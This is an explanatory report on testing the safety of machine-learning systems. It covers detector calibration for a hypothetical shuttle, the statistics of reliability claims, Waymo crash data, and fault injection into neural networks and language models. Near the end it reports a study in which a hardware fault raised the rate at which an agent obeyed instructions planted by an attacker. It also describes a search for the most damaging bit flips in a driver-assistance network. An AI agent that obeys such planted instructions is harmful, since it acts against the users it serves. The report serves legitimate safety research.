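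Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367. The confidence that small models state can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) refers to earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they were right or not.

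*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence on much harder material. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, then attempted 87 of them. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a conjecture it settled had about a 71% chance of having been given a higher probability than one it didn't. That is useful for deciding which conjectures to try first, but far too weak for a safety threshold.

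The models were working normally in all these tests. An agent that receives yesterday's timetable may read it correctly and state 95% confidence in a departure time that is wrong. The 95% could be an accurate estimate of how reliably the agent reads timetables, but it doesn't account for whether the timetable service is working.

### Recalibrating after a fault

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the model on damaged data. In *CRS-Bench*, recalibration cut the ECE by 54% to 77%, while AUROC hardly changed. The second result matters for the shuttle because recalibration can't restore contrast that the smear removed. If the smeared lens gives the man in the road a score of 0.03 and a stretch of empty road 0.025, dividing both raw outputs by 2 raises the scores to 0.15 and 0.14. The shuttle now brakes for the man, but also for the empty road.

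Recalibration also needs labelled images from the faulty state. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, calls recalibration without such labels difficult. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) proposes a way around this for a small robot car, using software that measures how unusual the current situation is and lowers the confidence accordingly. The calibration then depends on this separate measure responding to the fault.

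### A threshold for each fault state

The developer could instead lower the threshold when a lens is dirty. Kees and colleagues tested a version of this, using software that compares properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness with those of the training images and lowers the threshold as image quality falls. Average recall per image rose from 42.8% to 47.4%, while precision fell only from 99.6% to 98.4%. With another type of detector, recall rose from 60.5% to 62.7%. Both detectors still missed more than a third of the pedestrians.

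Taylor and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each kind of weather. With a single threshold, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, above the 20% limit. Separate thresholds kept the miss rate below that limit in fog, rain, sand and snow. But between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching detection even at a score of 0.001, so no threshold could recover them.

Under the cost rule, the threshold depends only on the costs, and mud on a lens doesn't change the cost assigned to a missed pedestrian. If the scores were true probabilities in every state, 0.05 would always be the right threshold. Taylor and colleagues found something close to this for weather. When they chose thresholds to minimise total cost, using a separate one for each condition changed that cost by no more than 3%. Separate thresholds helped only when the aim was a fixed miss rate. A developer who wants a lower threshold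 for a dirty lens should therefore be able to explain whether the scores no longer match true probabilities or the costs have changed. But a collision at 10 km/h does less harm, which is a reason for a higher threshold.

The shuttle has to detect which state it is in. Patel and Jung note that a threshold for rain requires a signal that detects rain, and that this signal's errors count towards the overall error rate. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera images alone and couldn't isolate fog.

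### Requiring several images in a row

The rule that two of three successive images must reach the threshold also protects the shuttle against brief faults, such as one garbled image. But it makes a lasting fault worse if the detector misses more than half of the images, because misses then tend to outnumber correct detections. If the detector misses 70% of images, for example, the formula 3p² − 2p³ gives a miss rate of 78% per person. As before, these figures assume independent misses.

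Requiring a change to persist is better suited to a monitor that looks for the fault itself. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes a robot that switches from LiDAR to radar in smoke. It ignores brief fluctuations in the LiDAR data and reacts when the data stays abnormal. Under a separate rule, missing data counts as stale after 1.5 seconds. The shuttle couldn't wait that long because it has to start slowing within half a second.

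### Whether a score threshold can detect faults

Suppose mud completely covers both lenses and the model remains perfectly calibrated. With no information from the cameras, the correct score is the share of images that contain a pedestrian, which is 0.01 on the shuttle's loop. That is below the 0.05 threshold, so the shuttle keeps driving even though its cameras can't detect anyone. The cost rule is working as designed, because it only compares braking with driving on for a single image and doesn't include the option of checking why the score is low.

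Treating a long run of low scores as a sign of a possible fault would be slow, because the early detector reported a pedestrian in only 293 of 10,000 images. At ten images a second, if images were independent, a healthy shuttle would have no detections in a given half-second 86% of the time. A gap without a detection would have to last about 23 seconds before its probability fell to one in a thousand, and the shuttle would travel nearly 130 metres in that time. Real pedestrians come in groups with gaps between them, so the wait would be even longer. *Available Guardrails* found a similar delay in a different setting, where monitoring caught a mild shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

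A model's other internal signals can also miss faults. Kees and colleagues added six simulated disturbances, including lens dirt and a defective shutter, to five images. Their measures of brightness, sharpness and similar properties responded to all six. When they instead used the internal features of a standard image recognition network, they couldn't reliably detect any. They attribute this to such networks learning to represent what is in a picture and to ignore small changes in its quality. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), which trains a driving model to rate the reliability of its own sensor data, reports that a shift in colour may produce only a weak response and that the rating stops being useful when the signal is lost completely. It suggests adding an external signal of sensor health.

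Scores can reveal a fault when the right answer is known in advance. If the developer put a life-size dummy beside the depot exit, a shuttle with no faults should score it highly on every lap, and a low score would indicate a fault. This check would catch a lens that has been getting dirtier for a week, but not mud that lands halfway round the loop. Meeting the half-second limit therefore requires a separate monitor that checks the images themselves.

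## How much testing an accuracy claim needs

The shuttle may miss at most 1% of pedestrians with both cameras working and 3% with one blocked, each at 95% statistical confidence. A few hundred test pedestrians are enough to show this, if they are well chosen. For the much rarer events that a safety argument depends on, the same calculation shows that testing would take thousands of years of driving.

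### Tests without a miss

Suppose the shuttle really misses a share p of pedestrians, and each test pedestrian is an independent random pick from the people on the loop. The chance that the shuttle detects n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants a test that a shuttle at the limit would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the statistical confidence. That means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

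n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

With C at 95% and p at 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the shuttle has to detect 299 pedestrians without a miss. For the 3% limit it has to detect 99. When p is small, the number needed at 95% confidence is close to 3/p.

The developer can also allow one miss. The chance of passing is then the chance of no misses plus the chance of exactly one, (1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and keeping this at or below 5% for the 1% limit takes 473 trials. The extra trials make it easier for a good shuttle to pass:

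| Limit | Misses allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3% | 0 | 99 | 22% | 74% |

A shuttle that misses only 0.5% of pedestrians, half of what the developer allows, would still fail the 299-person test more than three times out of four. Because small tests often fail good systems, developers are tempted to extend a test after a miss. If a developer plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one miss, the probability that a shuttle that misses exactly 1% will pass rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The developer therefore has to fix the number of trials and allowed misses beforehand.

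The two lenses need separate tests, so the minimum for the three states is 299 + 99 + 99 = 497 pedestrians. A pedestrian depends on the shuttle braking about once in 100 hours, so waiting for 299 such pedestrians would take about 30,000 hours. In practice the developer will stage most of the crossings, and then has to show that the staged pedestrians resemble the real ones.

### What the 95% refers to

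95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

The probability that a shuttle that passed the test misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians depends partly on how many of the designs tested were good, so it can be well below the 95% confidence level. Suppose 100 different designs take the 299-person test. Ten of them miss 0.1% of pedestrians, and the other 90 miss just over 1%. About seven of the good designs pass, and so do four or five of the bad ones, so more than a third of the designs that pass are over the 1% limit. This happens even when the test works as it should, because most of the designs were bad to begin with.

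To get the probability that a design is good, an assessor needs a "prior" probability, which expresses their belief about the design before the test. The assessor then updates it with the test results, which is called the Bayesian approach. Zhao and colleagues point out that people make decisions with both kinds of "confidence" although the two have "radically different meanings", so a safety document should state which one it uses.

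### Trials that count for less than one

The formula assumes independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls this assumption a postulate and considers it reasonable when demands on the software are rare and everything is effectively reset between them. Successive video frames are far from meeting either condition.

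Suppose one person in twenty wears a grey coat, and the shuttle misses all of them and nobody else, so its true miss rate is 5%. If the developer picks ten people at random and has each cross the road 30 times, there is a 60% chance that none of them wears grey and the shuttle passes all 300 trials. With 299 different people crossing once each, its chance of passing would be about one in 4.6 million. A test on 30 images of each of ten people has the same weakness as the repeated crossings.

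*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, seeing some failures can allow confidence in a limit to grow towards certainty. One plausible explanation is that an unbroken run of successes may come from a good system or from tests that keep repeating the same conditions, and a few scattered failures make the second less likely.

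Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence. Suppose the shuttle misses three of 299 people, the developer adds similar images to the training data, and the new version detects all 299. This shows that the developer fixed those three cases, but it no longer supports the 1% limit, because the test results influenced the training. The same problem develops more slowly when a developer never looks at the misses but keeps whichever of twenty versions scores best on the same set. Each final test therefore needs new people.

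Retraining produces a different model, so strictly the count goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make the software. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, list newer methods that reuse some of the evidence gathered before a change. One of these assumes that the change was an improvement, and the developer would have to defend that assumption.

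Many logs record that a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a detailed log may not be enough to determine whether a stop was needless. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

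### Thirty million hours

If events occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. Testing the shuttle's limit of one needless stop in 10 hours therefore takes 30 hours without a needless stop, which is easy to arrange. Testing a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour takes 30 million hours without a dangerous event. A single vehicle running day and night would need over 3,400 years, and 1,000 shuttles running ten hours a day would need more than eight, with no software updates during that time.

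The European Commission suggests a non-binding criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation for bringing driverless vehicles to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars (Annex II, point 7.1.1, footnote). Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services. The shuttle's invented target of 20 failures to brake in 100,000 hours would meet the criterion only if no more than one in 2,000 of those failures killed someone.

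In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They then examined the obvious ways to shorten the testing.

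One shortcut is to extrapolate from how the software improves as engineers remove bugs. In one cited experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 removals, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy does not remove the need for long tests, because it takes a long test to show that redundant parts fail independently. If separate teams write several versions of a program and a voter compares their outputs, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two would coincide roughly once in 10¹⁰ hours. But if they really coincided once in 10⁷ hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no coincidence, and the engineers would wrongly conclude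 that the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also report an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. The shuttle's two cameras are even less independent than those versions, because both feed the same model and a grey coat can make both fail at once.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They take an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer's probability that it will run for another t hours is then

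t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer can reach the same confidence with less testing only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and the researchers found little to justify one. For instance, the past success of a development method is weak support. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed next time, or 90% after eight successes out of eight.

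Some engineers take this to mean that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. The standards also give mixed guidance. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, defended the use of probabilities because the public benefits from a calculation that shows how little is known. They denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. They noted that faster computers now make very large simulated tests practical, but that it is then uncertain whether the simulator and its pass-or-fail verdicts are right.

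### The reply from conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues accept that road testing alone can't reach such targets, and look for a sound way to combine test results with what engineers already know. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has one, so analysts pick a convenient curve. When failures are rare, the shape of that curve can largely determine the result.

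Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. If a test of n miles or hours shows no failures, the worst case places the whole of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above the limit p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. The assessor's confidence that the rate is within p is then at least

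θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Take a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a goal ten times stricter, 10⁻⁸. To become 95% sure of the limit, the assessor needs:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Event-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |

With a prior of 90%, the fleet of 1,000 shuttles would finish in a little over two years instead of eight. With a prior of 50%, it would need slightly longer than under the classical rule.

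The argument depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues would base it largely on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only stops the vehicle. If the subsystem contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional means and look up how often similarly verified systems turned out to be sound. This is reasonable for a subsystem that stops the shuttle when a camera fails, but much less so for one that must detect a pedestrian the main model missed, because that also requires perception.

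The historical record also provides less evidence than it seems to. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a 90% prior would require eight earlier products that all met the goal. Showing that just one of them met 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 300 million event-free hours. Conservative Bayesian inference usefully prevents an assessor from introducing optimism through the shape of the prior distribution, but the assessor still has to find the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues concede that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

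### Splitting the risk by fault

Littlewood and Strigini prefer designs that don't require such extreme reliability from software. They also describe a way to split the claim into how likely a fault is and how the system behaves once it has occurred.

Suppose something blocks a shuttle's lens 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and a blockage leads to danger in at most 1 case in 1,000. Dangerous events then occur at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour. To support the 1-in-1,000 figure, the formula requires 2,995 blockages without a dangerous outcome. Causing them deliberately, at five minutes each, takes about 250 hours. Waiting for them to happen naturally would take about 30 million hours, which is the figure the developer was trying to avoid. The same formula sets how many bit flips to sample in a test of memory faults.

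If the developer shows each factor at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence for both together is slightly lower, at 90%. Keeping it at 95% means testing each factor at 97.5%, which raises the number of trials from 2,995 to 3,688.

The fault rate is the easier factor to measure. If the 1,000 shuttles suffer no more than 19 blockages in a month, over a total of 300,000 shuttle-hours, the developer can claim a rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour at 97.5% confidence. But the rate in a dry month is weak evidence of the rate in a wet one, and a count of silent faults includes only those that somebody eventually noticed. Rates also change with age, as the late processor defects at ByteDance suggest.

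It is harder to show that injected faults resemble real ones. Suppose one real blockage in 50 leaves half the lens clear, and the shuttle mishandles half of these. Real blockages then lead to danger in 1 case in 100, ten times the limit, and no number of successful trials with a fully opaque cover would reveal it. Trials may also be too short. If someone depends on the brakes once every 100 hours and the shuttle has a miss rate of 3%, driving for five hours with a blocked lens carries a 0.15% chance of missing a person. That exceeds the 1 in 1,000 limit even though the shuttle meets its 3% limit. To stay within both limits, staff would have to clean the lens within about three hours, and a five-minute trial can't show whether they do.

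The trials also need to be independent. Covering the same lens 2,995 times on the same empty straight gives little more evidence than one trial. Testers should draw the place, speed, light and nearby pedestrians at random from the conditions in the fault model, and restart the shuttle between trials. The drawback of restarting is that it clears problems that build up over a long day's running.

Even if all three premises hold, the 10⁻⁷ covers only one fault. Ten such faults contribute 10⁻⁶. The product also leaves out the case of the man in the grey coat, because nothing broke when the shuttle missed him. Littlewood and Strigini suggest cautiously assuming that the system fails whenever a fault outside the list occurs. The developer would then have to show that unlisted faults occur less than once in ten million hours, which, without other evidence, again takes 30 million hours of operation.

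### What Waymo's miles support

Few fleets have driven far enough for their records to bear on such rates. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
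| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These differences are far too large to be luck. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The comparison depends on some choices, such as Waymo's decision to raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

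An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxi Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, but its figures cover a later period and a different kind of crash.

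The data therefore support a claim about average driving on city streets, pooled over every software version Waymo has used. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate claim about deaths. It also says these statistics don't establish whether a release is safe enough, which it decides before the release through its safety case.

The fleet's 271.3 million miles provide much less evidence about any one rare fault. Assuming, for illustration, an average speed of 15 miles an hour, the cars drove for about 18 million hours. A fault that occurs once in ten million hours would have occurred about twice. If both outcomes were harmless, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault is dangerous no more than 78% of the time. The fleet might well provide useful evidence about a more common fault, but that would require records of each time the fault occurred and what the car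 did next, and Waymo's published tables give crash counts instead.

A crash rate can also stay low while a system responds badly. During the San Francisco power cut, some of Waymo's cars stood waiting for remote staff, which adds nothing to the injury figures unless someone is hurt. The cars that drove into closed freeway lanes are missing from the figures because the comparison leaves out freeways.

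## Evidence from injecting faults

Developers can't wait for a rare fault to occur to learn how a system handles it, so they cause the fault on purpose and record what happens. Engineers call this fault injection. Examples include covering the shuttle's lens and the EU's fault tests for automated parking. Most of the research, though, concerns faults inside the computer, which has billions of places where something can go wrong.

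### The steps of a campaign

Engineers call a planned series of injections a campaign. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, ran one on a small USB device for neural networks, disturbing its chip with electromagnetic pulses from a coil held just above it. Their tests of ResNet-50, a network that names the object in a photograph, had five steps:

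1. They fixed the fault model: one pulse of 160 nanoseconds at one spot above the chip, a second before or a second after the network started work.
2. They made a clean reference run on 512 photographs, without a pulse. The network named 78.1% of them correctly. They repeated this run each day in case the device itself was drifting.
3. In each trial they loaded the network, checked it on a photograph with a known answer, delivered the pulse and ran all 512 photographs. They reloaded the network between trials so that damage from one pulse couldn't affect the next.
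4. They sorted the trials into four outcomes, using fixed limits on the change in accuracy.
5. They estimated how often each outcome occurs from 256 trials at each timing.

| Outcome | Trials, pulse during the run | Trials, pulse before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 1 percentage point of the clean run | 122 | 138 |
| Accuracy off by 1 to 50 points | 7 | 0 |
| Accuracy down by more than 50 points until a reload | 79 | 68 |
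| Device stopped responding | 48 | 50 |

With the pulse during the run, accuracy collapsed in 79 of 256 trials, or 31% (95% confidence interval about 25% to 37%). But the researchers measured this rate at a spot they had picked because pulses there did damage. They had found it with a search program that favoured harmful settings, and they rightly excluded the search trials from the estimate.

The last column matters for a shuttle that loads its model at the depot, because the pulse hit an idle device after the network had passed its check. In 68 trials, nearly every later answer was wrong, and the device reported no error. A developer who checks the model only when loading it would miss these errors.

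An error rate calculated only from completed runs can also mislead, because it leaves out the faults that stop the device. With another network, VGG-11, 103 of the 256 pulses during the run stopped the device, making this the most common outcome.

### Realism and cost

The most realistic way to inject hardware faults is to put working hardware in a beam of particles. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, did this with a computer board running a small image classifier. They showed the classifier ten pictures in random order, none of a bird. In one block of 100 classifications, the first 61 were right and the other 39 were all "bird". The classifier ran at its usual speed, and the system log, memory test and power readings looked normal, although the memory test covered only 0.5% of the memory,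 so its result meant little. The wrong answers continued until a scheduled reload.

The campaign produced only nine events. The software gave wrong answers in two and stopped in the other seven. All nine happened under the wider of two beams, which also hit the memory chip. But the researchers couldn't attribute the events to the memory, because they had used the wider beam later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

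*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a beam test of a TPU, Google's AI chip. The chip had silent corruption about once per 14 to 20 rad of radiation, but crashed only about once per 5,000 rad. Silent errors were therefore at least 250 times as common as crashes. On Memon and colleagues' board, by contrast, the software stopped more often than it gave wrong answers. The ratio of silent errors to crashes depends on the chip, the software and what the testers count as one event, so a developer can't assume that another system's ratio applies to their own.

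*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that testers in a beam test see only the effect on the application's output. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) therefore simulates an AI chip's circuits, where testers can force a chosen storage cell to the wrong value and follow the error from there. Such simulations are slow. Those in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* took over three million computer hours for 63 small test programs on a cut-down model of a GPU.

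Software injection is much cheaper. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in values a real GPU was using as it ran language models. One flip changed or stopped the output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Many of these runs crashed because the damaged value was part of a memory address. The simplest injectors can't reproduce such crashes because they change only a network's weights and intermediate results. But developers can use them before the final hardware exists, according to Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) in *TreeFI*.

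| Method | Realism | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Particle beam on working hardware | Highest | Needs a special facility, yields few events, and makes causes hard to trace |
| Electromagnetic pulse on working hardware | Real hardware, artificial disturbance | Far cheaper than a beam, but gives no fault rates for normal use |
| Simulation of the circuits | Good if the circuit model is accurate | Very slow, and needs the chip's design |
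| Flipped bits in instructions on a real GPU | Includes crashes, but only approximates faults in the circuits | Fast enough for thousands of runs of a small language model |
| Flipped bits in weights and intermediate results | Lowest | Fastest, and independent of the hardware |

It makes sense to search widely first with the methods that need few resources, then use those that need more to check whether real hardware produces the same kinds of error.

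### One number, flipped by hand

A computer stores a standard 32-bit number as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values, they stand for

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.2 equals 1.6 × 2⁻³, so its stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping different bits gives very different results:

| Flipped bit | Stored exponent | New value |
|---|---|---|
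| None | 124 | 0.2 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 124 | 0.19999999 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 125 | 0.4 |
| Highest exponent bit | 252 | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Sign bit | 124 | −0.2 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. Chai and colleagues traced this flip in a language model, where it turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷ and the huge value spread through later calculations. Flips of that bit silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with below 1% for the low fraction bits.

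The effect also depends on the number being changed. The highest exponent bit of 3.0 is already 1, so flipping it turns the value into almost exactly zero. A network that adds up thousands of values can often tolerate losing one of them, but a single huge value outweighs all the others.

The number format matters for the same reason. Many language models use 16-bit numbers. The float16 format has five exponent bits, so the worst flip turns 0.2 into about 13,100. The bfloat16 format has eight exponent bits, so the worst flip again multiplies by 2¹²⁸. Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that language models recovered less well from flips in bfloat16 than in float16.

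### Choosing which faults to inject

Even a small network has too many bits to flip one at a time. For ResNet8, an image classifier, Bires and colleagues count 9.4 million possible injections in the intermediate results. Statistical fault injection tests a random sample instead. To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin e, the tester needs about

n = z² · p(1 − p) / e²

injections, where z is 2.58 for 99% statistical confidence. The tester doesn't know p beforehand and can assume the worst case, 0.5. A margin of one percentage point then takes about 16,600 injections. That buys one figure. A tester who wants a separate figure for each layer and each bit position soon needs hundreds of thousands.

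Bires and colleagues' method, TreeFI, reduces the number by using the fact that a flip's effect depends on the value. For each layer and bit, it divides the values that occur in the network into groups in which the flip causes a similar numerical change. This needs only arithmetic, with no faulty runs of the network. Each group gets a risk score r between 0 and 1, and a share of the injections proportional to

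W · √(r(1 − r))

where W is the share of values in the group. Groups with a score near 0 or 1 need few injections, because the outcome is easy to guess.

Suppose 90% of a layer's values have a risk score of 0.01 and the other 10% have a score of 0.5. Out of 1,000 injections, the first group gets about 640 and the second about 360. If the first group has no failures and the second fails 40% of the time, the estimated failure rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 40% = 4%. Dividing failures by injections would give about 14%, because the method tested the risky values far more often than they occur.

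On ResNet8, this cut the campaign from 740,354 injections to 34,934, and from over seven hours to 28 minutes. The largest reduction was 72.1-fold, from about 1.75 million injections to 24,254, for an image model called DeiT-Small. The average reduction was 44.9-fold for intermediate results and 11.2-fold for weights. Only ResNet8 was small enough to compare with a campaign that tried every fault, and in that comparison the average errors stayed within the one-point target.

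TreeFI counts a failure whenever the network's top-ranked label changes. For the shuttle, misclassifying a van as a lorry would count as much as misclassifying a pedestrian as a shadow, so a developer would need a different definition of failure. Better sampling doesn't make the fault model more realistic either. Bires and colleagues use single flipped bits and set aside whether such faults are realistic.

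### When a language model is most at risk

A language model reads the prompt and stores intermediate results, then produces the first token of its answer, and then adds the remaining tokens one by one. Huang and colleagues built LLMFI, a tool that injects a fault at a chosen stage of this process. They tested three models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google on thirteen tasks, including reasoning, mathematics and programming. They turned off random sampling so that they could attribute any change in an answer to the fault.

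The table shows the average accuracy of the three models on two of the tasks, after one flipped bit:

| Task and place of the fault | No fault | Reading the prompt | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, intermediate result | 83.7% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| Programming, intermediate result | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Programming, weight | 42.4% | 38.2% | 37.4% | 41.9% |

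Faults at the first token did the most damage in these tests. For the yes/no questions, this is largely because only the first token counts as the answer. In longer answers, a damaged weight did more harm than a damaged intermediate result because the model reused the weight for every later token.

Faults at later tokens can also reduce accuracy. In one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of the answer. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. The researchers suspect that later reasoning relies on the sensitive tokens, such as a number in a calculation.

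Some of the smallest drops in accuracy are weak evidence of resilience, because they occurred on questions in languages that the models handled badly. The models were already close to guessing on these questions and had little accuracy to lose.

The averages also don't show how much the damage depends on which bit flips. On the yes/no questions, flipping the highest exponent bit while Microsoft's model was reading the prompt cut accuracy from 84% to about 63%. If all 16 bits are equally likely to flip, that bit alone lowers the average by 21/16, or 1.3 points. The measured drop for random flips at that stage was also 1.3 points, so this one bit could account for roughly the whole loss.

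### From a wrong output to a failed task

A system may correct its model's mistake or make it worse. Rubey and colleagues followed models through complete tasks in 6,814 agent runs. In more than 4,300 of these runs the model was damaged by a fault, and the rest were clean.

Agents were able to repair some errors. In multi-turn tool-use tasks, agents that made a malformed tool call still completed the task in 3% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Some found that the change they had requested hadn't happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's required format and fixed it.

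Agents never recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its output limit, partly because the test software ended the run if a turn contained no valid action. A system that reloaded the model and tried again might do better.

Such repetition also made outputs longer. On a benchmark of household commands, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across all three benchmarks, runs with endless repetition accounted for 96% of the extra tokens. The typical faulty run was therefore only slightly longer than a clean one. If the agent has a deadline, the few runs that repeat endlessly can miss it even when their answers would have been harmless.

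The effects on security were harder to see. Rubey and colleagues tested whether agents obeyed instructions an attacker had planted in material they read. Attacks on their main model succeeded 32.7% of the time in clean runs and 32.5% in faulty ones. They then replayed one fault that had made an agent obey a planted instruction on all the tasks in that benchmark. Attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in a group of tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The agent's success rate on its proper tasks was 56.0% without the fault and 58.0% with it, so measuring task success alone would not have revealed the problem.

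The researchers had picked this fault because it had already caused harm, so the replay shows that such faults exist but not how common they are. In another benchmark, which tempts agents into harmful actions, faults raised the rate of harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% for one model and lowered it slightly for two others. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics.

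### Searching for the worst faults

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for harmful faults, unlike the agent study, where one turned up by chance. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, they tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a driving simulator. OpenPilot's network has over 53 billion possible pairs of bits to flip.

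Their search first ranks the network's weights by how strongly each affects the car's predicted path, and keeps the top 100. It then flips candidate bits in those weights, measures how far each flip moves the predicted path in a dangerous direction, such as to the left, and keeps the worst one. A second round adds another flip. During the simulated drive, the software switches to the damaged network at a vulnerable moment, for instance when the car is close behind another vehicle.

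| Faults injected | Unsafe distance to the car ahead | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% of runs | 1% of runs |
| Random pair of bits, random time | 0.5% | 1% |
| Searched-for pair, random time | 31% | 68% |
| Searched-for pair, chosen time | 42.25% | 76.00% |

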